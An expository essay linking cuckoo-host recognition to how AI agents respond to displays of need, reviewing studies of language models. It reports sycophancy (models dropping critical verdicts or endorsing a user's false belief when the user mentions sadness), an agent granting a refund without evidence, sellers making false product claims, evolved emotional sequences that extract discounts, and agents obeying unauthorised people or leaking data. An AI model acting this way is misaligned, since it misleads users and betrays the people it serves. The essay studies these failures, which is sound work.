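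The warblers also reject more eggs when the danger from cuckoos is greater. When Davies and a colleague placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the rejection of well-matched eggs rose to 56 percent. Between 1985 and the late 1990s, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs at Wicken Fen fell from 22 percent to between 2 and 6 percent, and the share of poorly matched model eggs that the warblers rejected fell from 75 to 25 percent. Davies thinks this drop in rejection was too quick for genetic change and that individual birds were responding to the number of cuckoos.

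The biologist Kern Reeve described the general problem in 1989 with the idea of an acceptance threshold. A receiver compares each individual with a template of its own kind and accepts any whose difference x from the template is below a threshold t. Its own young vary and good impostors resemble them, so the two groups overlap. Lowering t keeps out more impostors but rejects more of the receiver's own young. The best threshold is the point where the two expected losses balance:

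p · f_impostor(t) · L_accept = (1 − p) · f_own(t) · L_reject

Here p is the share of impostors, each f is how common a difference of t is in its group, L_accept is the loss from accepting an impostor, and L_reject is the loss from rejecting one's own. The table shows how the best threshold depends on p. It uses invented values and assumes that both mistakes are equally bad and that the differences in each group follow a bell curve, with the two averages two standard deviations apart.

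| Share of impostors | Own young rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 38% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 90% |

The receiver's eyesight is equally good in every row. When impostors are rare, almost every individual that looks slightly odd is one of the receiver's own, so the receiver does best with a lenient rule that lets most impostors in. A host that accepts a cuckoo may therefore be following its best available policy, even though that policy has a very bad result in that nest.

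Birds that are good at spotting cuckoo eggs still feed cuckoo chicks, partly because each egg they throw out leaves one fewer chick to detect, so they gain less from recognising chicks. Chick recognition should be more likely to evolve where hosts cannot tell cuckoo eggs from their own.

Davies reviews evidence that some hosts of the brown-headed cowbird accept its eggs when they would clearly do better to reject them. The cowbird has spread across North America during the last two centuries as people cleared the forests. Species that it has only recently begun to use reject its eggs less often than its old hosts do, probably because they have not had time to evolve a defence.

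### When learning makes things worse

Hosts learn what their own eggs look like, but in 1993 Arnon Lotem argued that learning to recognise their chicks would do more harm than good when the parasite chick empties the nest. If a host learned from a first brood that consisted of one cuckoo, it would take the cuckoo as its template and reject its own young from then on. Davies reports Lotem's conclusion that hosts of such parasites do better to accept any chick in the nest.

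A simplified calculation shows why hosts would seldom benefit from learning to recognise their chicks. Let p be the chance that any given brood contains a cuckoo, and suppose that a host learns once, from its first brood, and recognises chicks perfectly afterwards. Learning then makes a difference to a later brood in only two cases. If the first brood held a cuckoo and the later one does not, the host rejects its own chicks and loses a whole brood. If the first brood was its own and the later one is a cuckoo, the host rejects the cuckoo and saves the effort of raising it. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so however common cuckoos are, learning is worthwhile only if the effort saved is worth more than an entire brood. It seldom would be, because by then the cuckoo has already destroyed the eggs. At best the host saves some weeks of work and perhaps has time for another attempt.

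When a parasite instead shares the nest with the host's young, a host whose first brood is mixed learns both kinds of chick and goes on accepting both, so it is no worse off than one that never learned. If most first broods are free of parasites, most hosts learn to recognise odd chicks, and parasites do better if they resemble the host's young. Davies notes that parasitic chicks tend to resemble host chicks more when the two grow up together. The chicks of African Vidua finches even match the mouth markings of the host chicks beside them.

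Lotem's argument applies to a receiver that takes its template from whatever is in the nest, but not to one with a safer source, and at least one host of a chick-evicting cuckoo has overcome the problem. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, showed that superb fairy-wrens desert some of the bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests, using the structure of the begging call as one of their cues. Kilner told Sridhar that the discovery was "a complete shock at the time", and that researchers still do not know exactly why reed warblers fail to do the same.

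Fairy-wren mothers may even supply the cue themselves. Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported in 2012 that a female calls to her eggs during incubation, and that her chicks' begging calls later contain elements of that call. When the researchers moved eggs between nests, the chicks' calls most resembled the foster mother's, which suggests that they had learned them inside the egg. Adults responded less to begging calls from cuckoos, or from fairy-wrens of other nests, than to those from chicks hatched in their own nest. The team calls the shared element a password. Because the mother knows the password before any egg hatches, a cuckoo in her first brood cannot make her learn the wrong cue, as Lotem described.

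Each fairy-wren family also has its own password, so a bronze-cuckoo that hatches with a general fairy-wren call would still lack it, unless it too had learned it inside the egg. But fairy-wrens do not reject every bronze-cuckoo. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) reviews evidence that these cuckoos have evolved to resemble fairy-wren chicks because hosts reject cuckoo chicks that do not.

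All these defences help hosts tell whether a chick is their own, but not how hungry it is, so a fairy-wren chick that gives the right password could still exaggerate its hunger.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Reed warblers evolved to respond to the calls of their own brood, because those were the calls most of their ancestors heard from the nest. A cuckoo chick exploits this response from outside the brood. A trained agent can have the same weakness. Yoshida and Man's decoder, for example, works reliably only for a Partner that shares the Possessor's encoder. The results from swallows and blackbirds suggest that a receiver may respond more or less strongly to unfamiliar signals than to familiar ones. That uncertainty favours a signaller that can try many displays and keep the one that works. The bronze-cuckoos in the thornbill nests may have done something like this, since they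 had no thornbill chicks to copy and the foster parents' feeding was their most likely guide.

The mathematics of thresholds also applies to designed agents, and the best threshold again depends on how common impostors are. If a designer sets an agent's threshold while false displays are rare, the agent will accept most of them, and that threshold will be right only while they stay rare.

Both exploitation and defence can spread faster among artificial agents than among cuckoos and their hosts. A cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season, each in a separate nest, and an improved call spreads only as fast as cuckoos breed. A warbler that raises a cuckoo loses one brood, and its neighbours are no worse off. A false display that works on one copy of a program should work on every identical copy, so it could go from rare to common within days. A developer can also correct every copy at once, while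 hosts may need many generations to evolve a new response.

The purpose of the care may also differ. A warbler has no evolutionary reason to feed a starving cuckoo, so the chick's identity matters more than its hunger. A machine built to relieve anyone's distress would have no young of its own to favour, so it could rightly feed the cuckoo if the cuckoo was as hungry as it sounded and no other chick in the nest needed the food more.

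## What language-model agents do when shown distress

Language models have no drive coupled to a user's condition, so experiments on them provide only indirect evidence about homeostatically coupled agents. But developers train these models on human writing and on people's ratings of their answers, and both probably teach a model to be lenient with someone who seems to be in trouble. Researchers have also measured how language models respond when the only sign of trouble is a sentence in a prompt, which nobody has yet done with a coupled agent. The models in these experiments can too readily give agreement, a lower price or a refund, rather than food.

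### Users who mention their mood

Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether knowing a user's mood makes this worse. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first judged the post as a story about an unnamed narrator. It then received the same post as a message from the user, and Li and colleagues counted how often a verdict against the narrator disappeared from the reply. (GPT-4.1 classified the replies, and it agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 140.)

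Even with no information about mood, the two newest of the seven models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dropped 41 and 28 percent of their critical verdicts, and Llama 3.3 dropped 46 percent. Few verdicts moved in the other direction. Flattery may not explain all of this gap, because the first prompt asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions and the second contained only the post.

Li and colleagues then added a line of background saying that the user had been feeling, for example, lonely. This comparison is cleaner because the prompts differ only in that line. Loneliness raised the share of dropped verdicts by 12.9 percentage points on average, distress by 10.3, and joy by 7.8. Li and colleagues call the user's mood a "vulnerability signal", but a joyful user is not obviously vulnerable. Most of the effect seems to come from mentioning any feeling at all. The difference between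 loneliness and joy, about 5 points, is a better estimate of what the display of need adds.

The models could not check the user's mood, but a single line about it was enough to change their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the mood. Claude changed little when the mood was given as background information, but it dropped its critical verdicts 16 points more often when the user had mentioned being distressed earlier in the conversation. A test that presents the mood in only one of these ways could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

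In a second test, the models responded to 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. When a model had disagreed with an opinion, the user's distress rarely made it agree, but more often made it stop taking a position. For GPT-4o, the share of disagreements that changed to no position rose by 58 percentage points when the user was distressed and by 63 when the user was angry. Anger had at least as large an effect as distress, which again suggests that the model was not responding specifically to need.

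A user who feigns loneliness to get a kinder verdict will often get one, but it is doubtful that they benefit. Like the Partner that fakes hunger at its set point, they can obtain more of something without being better off. A user who really is lonely may lose advice that would have helped if they are given a kinder verdict instead.

### Training a model to be warm

In the worked example with the Possessor and the Partner, a larger coupling weight meant a smaller lie was enough. Language models have no coupling weight, but developers can train them to sound more caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how such training affects a model's answers. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to make the replies warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models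 on the rewritten replies, then tested them on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 on the medical questions. The next table shows how this gap changed when the user added a personal remark to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
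|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Anger or happiness | no significant change from 7.4 |
| How much or how little depended on the answer | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |

Sadness had an effect here that anger and happiness did not, so this is better evidence than the Reddit experiment that a display of distress itself matters. Users with a lot at stake have a greater need for a correct answer, but oddly, mentioning the stakes did not make the warm models any more careful relative to the originals. That result combines high and low stakes, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

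Warm models were also more likely than the original models to endorse a user's mistake, by 11 percentage points when the user stated a wrong belief and by 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. For instance, if a user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat, the original model would correct the error, while the warm one would sympathise and agree.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other causes. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so they had not become generally compliant. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

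Warmth training differs from raising the coupling weight because it taught the models to imitate a style, and nothing in it depended on how the user fared afterwards. A model rewarded for the user's actual health would have a strong reason to correct a sad person's mistake about medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to leave such mistakes uncorrected from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who prefer warmth to correctness. Under either explanation, sounding caring would be a weakness whether or not the agent is set up to care.

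### Tone without need

Emotional messages can affect a model even when they express no need. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had participants use GPT-4o to draft a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints, then ask it to improve the draft in follow-up messages with an assigned tone. Raters who did not know which tone each participant had used scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 for a neutral tone, 3.70 for praise and 3.53 for anger. Blame averaged 3.32, which was not reliably different from neutral.

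Participants in the study by Bernays and colleagues expressed emotions on instruction, whatever they really felt, and had no real need for the model to relieve. Their tone was enough to affect the model's responses. But participants wrote their own messages, and an angry message may also say more precisely what is wrong with a draft. The study accounted for message length, but a short complaint can still be specific. It also tested an ethical dilemma, with borderline results that the paper's abstract and results section describe differently.

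Praise and anger can also change a model's output, so an experiment that compares a distressed user only with a neutral one cannot show that the model responded to need.

### Begging for a better price

The closest thing to a test of exaggerated need is a bargaining game. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six language models haggle over a single item in 1,737 rounds. The item cost the seller 40 units of play money, and the buyer was willing to pay up to 60. The buyer won if the price was below 50, and the seller won if it was above 50. The players were given personas, including a "desperate" one told to exaggerate its neediness, beg and plead. A "control" player had no persona.

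| | Buyer: rounds won | Buyer: average price | Seller: rounds won | Seller: average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48% | 51.0 | 33% | 47.5 |
| Desperate | 61% | 46.7 | 44% | 47.5 |
| Competitive | 63% | 46.4 | 65% | 56.0 |

Pleading saved buyers about 4 units, roughly as much as aggressive bargaining did. Desperate sellers won more rounds than control sellers but got the same price on average, and they did much worse than aggressive sellers. The wording of the instructions may partly explain the sellers' results. In their printed example, Jeon and colleagues tell a seller to plead to lower the amount it spends, which makes sense only for a buyer.

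The same example suggests why pleading can work. The seller opens at 80, lamenting its hardships. The buyer, which has the competitive persona, writes in its private reasoning that the appeal looks like a negotiation tactic, and it offers 40. Later the seller, by now "on the verge of tears", claims it will default on its loans if it goes below 50. The buyer accepts, reasoning that the seller's emotional state suggests 50 is the seller's true limit and that this is well below the buyer's own maximum of 60.

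Judging by its written reasoning, the buyer took the seller's tears as evidence of the lowest price the seller would accept, and never felt sorry for the seller. The evidence was false, since the seller would have profited at any price above 40. A display of need can therefore exploit a receiver that has no concern for the signaller. In the grid world, the cognitive Possessor was immune because the Partner had nothing it wanted. A bargainer, however, can lose a worthwhile deal if the other side walks away, so it has a selfish reason to pay attention to signs of desperation.

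### Sadness, anger and sales pressure

The evolutionary search in *EvoEmo* built sequences from six emotions and a neutral state, favouring those that quickly won the buyer large discounts. For comparison, some buyers expressed a single emotion throughout, and its effect depended on the seller's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers were susceptible to sadness and fear, while GPT-5-mini sellers resisted both but yielded to anger and disgust. Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers hardly responded to any constant negative emotion.

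The evolved sequences got better prices from all three. In one series of tests, the buyers' average saving rose from 11 percent after one round of evolution to 42 percent after five. However, the buyers faced the same opponents in the final tests as during evolution, so the results show how much a seller concedes to a buyer who has practised on it. A manipulator would have plenty of opportunity to practise on a commercial model, because many copies are in use at once. But since the sequences could mix all the emotions, their success is weak evidence about displays of need in particular.

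In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to buyers and sellers separately. They tested all 36 combinations of five emotions and a neutral state, using 350 real products and five models, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. In half the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so about half should have ended without a deal whatever the emotions. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, with a failed negotiation counted as no discount.

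| Buyer's assigned emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Discount averaged over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, but they closed so few deals that they gained little overall. They may have rejected all but excellent offers. Sad buyers got slightly larger discounts than neutral buyers but closed fewer than half as many deals.

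These figures reflect the buyers' behavior more than the sellers' sympathy. Luca and colleagues told each agent which emotion to show and, in the main experiment, how to behave, and the buyer decided when to accept or walk away. An angry buyer that rejects every offer will get no deals, however sympathetic the seller is. The sellers' emotions are a better test, because the buyer made the final decision. Sad sellers did about as well as neutral ones, reaching a deal in 11.4 percent of negotiations compared with 12.3 percent, with average markups of 13.0 and 12.8 percent. But the instruction for sadness asked only for moderate flexibility, and no seller was told to claim hardship.

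*EvoEmo* has the same problem, because a buyer instructed to feel angry may also make lower offers. To isolate the effect of the emotional wording, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the offers fixed, much as the thrush experiment used a loudspeaker to vary the sound while keeping the chick the same.

Some tactics that *EvoEmo* reports have nothing to do with need. Sellers threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and some made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. The deadlines exploit a buyer's fear of missing out. The false claims are ordinary fraud, and a buyer could expose many of them by inspecting the product. *EvoEmo* attributes these tactics to its optimisation, but that optimisation shaped only the buyers' emotions. The sellers had no emotional instructions, so the tactics more likely came from their original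 training.

### When the model can ask for proof

The models in the mood and warmth experiments had only the user's word to go on, but a company can give its customer service model a rule to follow or evidence to ask for. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) includes dialogues about complaints over delivered food. In one, the customer refuses to send photos and demands a refund. The model notes the refusal in its private reasoning but goes ahead with the refund. It could have held out for the photos, but it gave in, more to the customer's insistence than to any display of need. In another dialogue, a different model keeps to a policy of "no evidence, no refund" but repeats generic apologies until the conversation stalls. The commentary on this dialogue treats it as a failure, and a customer with a genuine complaint would probably see it the same way.

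A model can keep to a rule and still be sympathetic. In a case from *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit is 14, and threatens to leave bad reviews. An untrained model repeats the policy, and the customer gets angrier. After training, the model acknowledges the customer's feelings, asks what the real problem is and offers a remedy that the policy allows, which the customer accepts. Li and colleagues similarly recommend separating a sympathetic tone from the underlying judgement. This is a single case, selected as an illustration. A fixed rule stops false pleas from succeeding, but it also prevents exceptions for people whose need is real.

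### Newer models

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1, which are newer than the models in the mood and warmth experiments. In 900 sessions, a user whose distress grew over three turns asked for help choosing a luxury item to boost their self-esteem. The models repeatedly agreed that the world is unkind to people without status, discouraged the purchase, and then gave detailed help with it. The distress may not have caused this, since buying a handbag is a harmless request and a model would presumably help a calm user too.

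In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break autonomous agents that ran on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them or disclosed sensitive information, but in one case an agent rejected an attempt at manipulation. Because the study is a collection of cases, it cannot show how often social pressure works on such agents, or whether displays of distress work better than other kinds of pressure.

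A search of work published up to October 2026 found no measurement of whether models released since mid-2026 give more to users who display need. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) includes Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it tests the reverse problem, whether a company's assistant will manipulate distressed customers. The older results do not show that newer models are consistently more resistant. GPT-5 dropped more of its critical verdicts than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both date from 2025, and GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 yielded to different emotions. A display that fails on one company's model may therefore still work on another's.

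## Whether coupling must rest on verified access to the state

A receiver that judges need by its display can give too much, whether it is a warbler feeding a nestling or a chatbot answering a tearful customer. The obvious remedy is verified state access, a reading of another's state that the other cannot alter without altering the state itself. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature, rather than asking whether the patient feels feverish, comes close to having this access, but a patient left alone with the thermometer can still raise the reading by holding it against a hot-water bottle.

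The argument that coupling requires such access has four premises:

1. A coupled agent acts on its estimate of the other's state.
2. Whoever controls the display controls the estimate.
3. Some signallers gain by misleading.
4. Nothing but verified access prevents this.

If all four are true, coupling is safe only with verified access.

The first premise holds almost by construction. The main exception is Yoshida and Man's affective Possessor, which stops responding to the Partner after training. The other premises are less secure.

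### What a display can reveal

As a Partner's energy rises from −1 to 1, its five-number expression traces a path through the space of all possible expressions. Yoshida and Man's encoder has one hidden layer of 20 simple units, each of which can bend the path at most once. Honest expressions all lie on this path, which contains almost none of the possible combinations of five numbers.

Suppose that, in a toy version with two numbers, the honest display is the energy level followed by its square. A Partner at −0.1 shows (−0.1, 0.01), and a Partner at −0.8 shows (−0.8, 0.64). A crude liar at −0.1 that changes only the first number shows (−0.8, 0.01), which no honest Partner would show. The closest honest display comes from a Partner at about −0.52, and even that is a poor match.

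The Possessor already has what it needs to detect crude fakes. It could decode the Partner's expression into an energy level, put that level through its own encoder, and compare the result with the expression it saw. Yoshida and Man did not include this check. Their decoder produces an energy level from any five-number expression, and its published description mentions nothing that would keep that level between −1 and 1. A Partner that could set the five numbers freely might therefore find an expression that decodes to −3. The drive would then be 9, nine times that of a Partner on the point of death.

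The check cannot catch a Partner that enters a false energy level into the true encoder. The encoder then produces exactly the expression that a starving Partner would show, so no analysis of the expression can tell the two apart. Noise would also make small lies harder to detect. If honest displays varied a little, the path would widen into a band, and a slightly false display could fall within it.

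A receiver that watches for longer can learn more. In the five-position world, energy falls by only 0.003 at each step, so a display that drops from −0.1 to −0.8 in one step must be false. A liar could avoid such a jump only by lying from the start and always by the same amount.

Even that would fail if the Possessor knew the Partner's starting level, because the Partner eats only what the Possessor passes to it. After 100 steps and two meals, a Partner that started at 0 must be at −0.1, whatever it displays. A Possessor that counted steps and meals could therefore calculate the level without a display or a meter. This undermines the second premise, because whoever controls the display controls the estimate only when the receiver has no other evidence.

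Such bookkeeping depends on a closed world with one source of food and a fixed rate of loss. In the two-dimensional field, the partner can also feed itself, and accidents can cause genuine sudden drops. But a receiver can sometimes check a claim against the partner's behavior. Agents in the field cannot move when their state is below −0.7, so one that displays −0.8 while walking is lying. To keep up the lie, it would have to stand still and stop foraging.

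### Learning to overstate a claim

In the grid world, a Partner that cared about the Possessor as much as about itself would have no reason to lie. But the third premise requires only that some signallers gain by misleading, and there is evidence that artificial agents can learn to mislead.

*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives one indivisible resource per round to one of several agents. The planner tries to give the resource to whichever agent values it most, but it knows the agents' values only from their reports. A standard method keeps the planner within a long-term budget by adjusting internal prices after every round. In simulations of this method, agents that learned by trial and error came to misreport their values, and the resource more often went to the wrong agent.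 The planner resembles a coupled agent in that it seeks the good of others and must rely on their reports, though it has no drive.

### Staying honest without a meter

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Costly signals can keep begging honest without verification, and Dai and colleagues designed a rule that does the same with payments. It builds on the older idea that the winner should pay what its win takes from the others. Suppose two claimants value a resource at 0.8 and 0.3. If both tell the truth, the first gets it and pays 0.3. The second could win by claiming 0.9, but it would then pay 0.8 for something worth only 0.3 to it.

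A claimant might still lie now to influence later prices. Dai and colleagues therefore hold the prices fixed for long stretches and add random exploration, so that a claimant who lies loses more immediately than they could gain later. They prove that nearly truthful reporting is an equilibrium under these rules. As the number of rounds grows, the average loss per round compared with the best possible allocation shrinks towards zero.

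Payments work better for settling competing claims to computer time than for answering pleas for food, because a starving Partner may have nothing to pay with and a rich claimant can outbid a hungry one.

Mutual coupling also weakens the incentive to lie, but a partner can easily fake a declaration of concern, so the receiver would have to verify the partner's coupling weight instead of its energy. That could be easier, because energy changes all the time, whereas a machine's coupling weight is part of its design. An inspector could check the weight once and then make sure that nobody changed it.

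A ceiling on help limits the damage from lying but leaves the incentive to lie in place. Some ceilings also remove the Possessor's immediate reward for feeding the Partners that need food most. Suppose the Possessor reads every displayed deficit above 0.5 as 0.5. If a Partner at −0.8 eats a meal and rises to −0.7, the Possessor reads 0.5 both times and gets no immediate reward for feeding it.

A limit on the number of meals avoids this. In the five-position world, one meal every 33 steps would replace the energy that an honest Partner uses, and no lie could get a dishonest one more than that. But a Partner arriving at −0.7 would need seven extra meals to recover. Allowing unused meals to accumulate would cover some such emergencies.

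Receivers can also trust signallers according to their track record. This works only if receivers later find out, in at least some cases, whether a signal was true, so a track record depends on earlier verification. Signallers must also be unable to change their identity. A program that can open a new account after every lie always has a clean record, and if receivers respond by distrusting all newcomers, they will turn away strangers in real need.

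### Checking one claim in three

A receiver that can verify claims does not have to verify all of them. Suppose that a lie gains the signaller 0.3 if nobody detects it and loses it 0.6 if somebody does. If the receiver checks a share p of claims at random, the average gain from lying is

0.3(1 − p) − 0.6p = 0.3 − 0.9p

which is negative when p is more than one third. Checking slightly more than one claim in three is therefore enough to deter lying. The necessary share depends on the penalty, as these invented figures show.

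| What a liar loses if caught | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from the help | all of them |
| 0.3 | more than 1 in 2 |
| 0.6 | more than 1 in 3 |
| 2.7 | more than 1 in 10 |

The economic theory behind this comes from *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In its basic model, one person has an uncertain income that only he can see, and another person insures him against a bad year. A check reveals the income without error but uses up resources. If checks cannot be random, the best contract resembles insurance with a deductible. The insured person claims, and submits to a check, only when his income is below a certain level, and he bears smaller losses himself.

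Townsend then showed that random checks can do better. If a check is certain and a caught liar loses everything, the threat is stronger than it needs to be, so the insurer can save resources by checking a little less often without making lying worthwhile. Checks can be rarer when a liar has more to lose.

Real checks make mistakes, unlike the checks in Townsend's model. If a check misses one lie in five, the receiver in the example must check more than 5 claims in 12. If it also wrongly convicts one honest claimant in twenty, honest claimants will lose an average of about 0.0125 per claim to the penalty, in addition to any help they are wrongly denied.

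Random checking also requires persistence. Once it has deterred all the liars, every claim is true and checking seems wasteful, so a person would be tempted to stop. Townsend assumes that a device such as an urn, known to both sides, determines which claims to check. Designers could build such a device into an artificial agent, which might then keep to the policy better than a person.

In Townsend's model, the check comes before the transfer. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies checks made after the resource is handed over, in a setting with no payments and limited punishment. Later checks suit urgent need better because agents can get help without waiting to be checked.

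Audits are a form of verified access, so they show that a receiver can manage with much less than a constant reading of everyone's state, not that it can manage with no verified access at all. The fourth premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version is plausible. Where signallers cannot pay and lying carries no penalty of its own, a receiver that wants to prevent exploitation rather than just limit it will usually need to verify something at some point.

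### When doubt becomes neglect

Guarding against false displays creates the danger of dismissing real ones. A coupled agent that could choose how far to believe a display could get relief by deciding that a sufferer is really fine, as Byrnes says people can.

A Possessor could have a strong incentive to decide that its Partner is lying. With a coupling weight of 0.5, feeding a Partner that displays −0.8 lowers the Possessor's drive by 0.075. Deciding that the Partner is lying lowers it by 0.32, more than four times as much, and saves the walk to the food.

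Yoshida and Man's Possessor cannot escape in this way, because its decoder is not trained on reward. A designer who added a lie detector could accidentally remove this protection. A detector trained on the agent's reward would tend to learn that Partners in distress are liars, so the designer could train it only on cases where the truth is known. The agent should also be unable to lower its drive by keeping a Partner out of sight, which it could do if the drive counted only Partners in view.

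Neglect is also harder to discover than exploitation. A helper may later notice that a liar it fed is thriving, but it may never hear again of someone it wrongly turned away. A Partner that has given up crying can also look like one that has recovered. Receivers that audit claims should therefore check some they refused as well as those they granted.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Even a perfect measure of need would not protect a helper from people who put themselves in need to get help, because their need is real. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in 1975 as the Samaritan's dilemma. As ProMarket recounts, Buchanan's Samaritan gives money to someone who takes it and does not work. If the Samaritan refused, the recipient would eventually start working, but the Samaritan would first have to watch him go hungry. Buchanan thought most people had become too "soft" to do this.

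This example uses invented figures. The recipient decides whether to work, and the helper then sees his true condition and decides whether to help. Helping lowers the helper's own wellbeing by 2, and the helper's total includes half of the recipient's wellbeing.

| Recipient | Helper | Recipient's wellbeing | Helper's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Does not help | 6 | 3 |
| Works | Helps | 8 | 2 |
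| Stays idle | Does not help | 0 | 0 |
| Stays idle | Helps | 7 | 1.5 |

The helper does better by helping the recipient only if he is idle. The recipient can foresee this, and he gets 6 by working and 7 by staying idle. He therefore stays idle, and the helper ends up with 1.5 instead of 3 even though neither has deceived the other.

A helper that counted less than about 29 percent of the recipient's wellbeing would escape the dilemma, because it would not help him when he was idle, so he would work. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* similarly finds, in a formal version of Buchanan's game, that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to be firm enough to escape the dilemma.

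A patient helper might withhold help for a while to change the recipient's behaviour. Suppose the game repeats at every step and the helper discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, as Yoshida and Man's agents do. The helper earns 1.5 per step if it gives in. If it refuses, it earns nothing while the recipient stays idle, then 3 per step once the recipient starts working. Refusing is worthwhile only if the recipient starts working within 68 steps, so a recipient that can survive longer has a reason to hold out.

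Some helpers may not even try to prevent exploitation. Buchanan's Samaritan objects to supporting an idle recipient because he helps in order to change the recipient's behaviour and gets no pleasure from giving. ProMarket points out that a Samaritan who enjoyed helping enough would be satisfied even while doing all the work, so the dilemma would disappear. A coupled agent might likewise feed an idle partner indefinitely, with nothing in its reward to indicate a problem.

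### Who decides first

Dijkstra (2007) showed in *Samaritan versus rotten kid* that the outcome depends on who decides first. The recipient can get more help by working less if he decides first, but not if the Samaritan has already fixed the amount of help. In the example above, a helper that could commit in advance to giving nothing would end up with 3.

Deciding last can also be an advantage. Dijkstra compares the Samaritan's dilemma with Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", in which a selfish child behaves well because a caring parent will hand out money afterwards. Suppose a family has 10 units of money, which the parent will split equally with the child. The child could do something that brings him 1 unit and costs the parent 3. The family would then have 8 units and the child's share would fall from 5 to 4, so he is better off not doing it.

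According to Dijkstra, the difference is whether the selfish person can change how much the altruist must pay to improve his wellbeing. The child can't, because a unit of money is worth one unit to him whatever he does. The idle recipient lowers the amount by earning nothing, because money then does him more good.

The squared drive in Yoshida and Man's equations has the same weakness, because a Partner that lets itself go hungry makes each meal more rewarding for the Possessor to give. A drive equal to the deficit would remove this incentive to go hungry, but the Possessor would then have no reason to feed a starving Partner before a slightly hungry one.

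A coupled agent also normally decides last, because it responds to the partner's current state. In *To Help or not to Help*, Schmidtchen considered punishment in a repeated game, changes to the structure of the game, and delegating the decision to someone else, and concluded that only delegation works. The decision could be delegated to a designer, who would set limits on help that the agent cannot relax, however pitiful the case. The limits would need an exception for accidents, so the agent would have to know both how the need arose and how large it was.

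### Altruists who cannot punish

Verified access also does not help an agent that knows a partner has cheated but cannot bring itself to respond. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruism does not necessarily improve family life, because altruists are often open to exploitation, which can lead family members to behave in ways that leave all of them worse off. Altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal, which makes their agreements hard to enforce.

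In an invented example, two agents agree to share food. One can break the agreement and gain 3. The other can then end the partnership, which would leave it 1 better off and the cheat 4 worse off. An indifferent agent would end the partnership, so breaking the agreement would leave the cheat 1 worse off overall. An agent with a coupling weight of 0.5 would also count half of the cheat's loss as its own, making the end of the partnership a net loss of 1, so it would stay and the cheat would keep the 3.

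In this example, any coupling weight above 0.25 makes the threat empty. Both agents know everything that has happened, so a better meter would change nothing. A caring agent that foresaw the betrayal might refuse to share, and both would then lose the benefits of sharing.

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark also argue that an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. For example, a helper that expects its partner to waste its own supplies and then beg might use up its reserves early, so it has nothing left to give.

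Audits have the same problem. With a coupling weight of 0.5, an agent that takes 0.6 from a liar loses 0.3 itself, so it has a reason to overlook the lie. An automatic penalty, or one imposed by somebody else, would be a more credible deterrent.

### Whose set point is right

If a Partner at −0.1 claims a set point of 0.7, the disagreement is about the set point rather than the measured state, so a more accurate meter would not settle whose set point to use.

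In the five-position world, the survival limits offer a way to settle which set point a Partner needs. Yoshida and Man regard the quantities an agent regulates as fundamental to its viability, and agents in this world survive only while their energy stays between −1 and 1. A set point of 0 leaves the most room for error on both sides, whereas a Partner at 0.7 would be only three meals from the upper limit. In the two-dimensional field, only low energy ends the episode, so a Partner that wanted to keep a reserve would have a better case for a higher set point.

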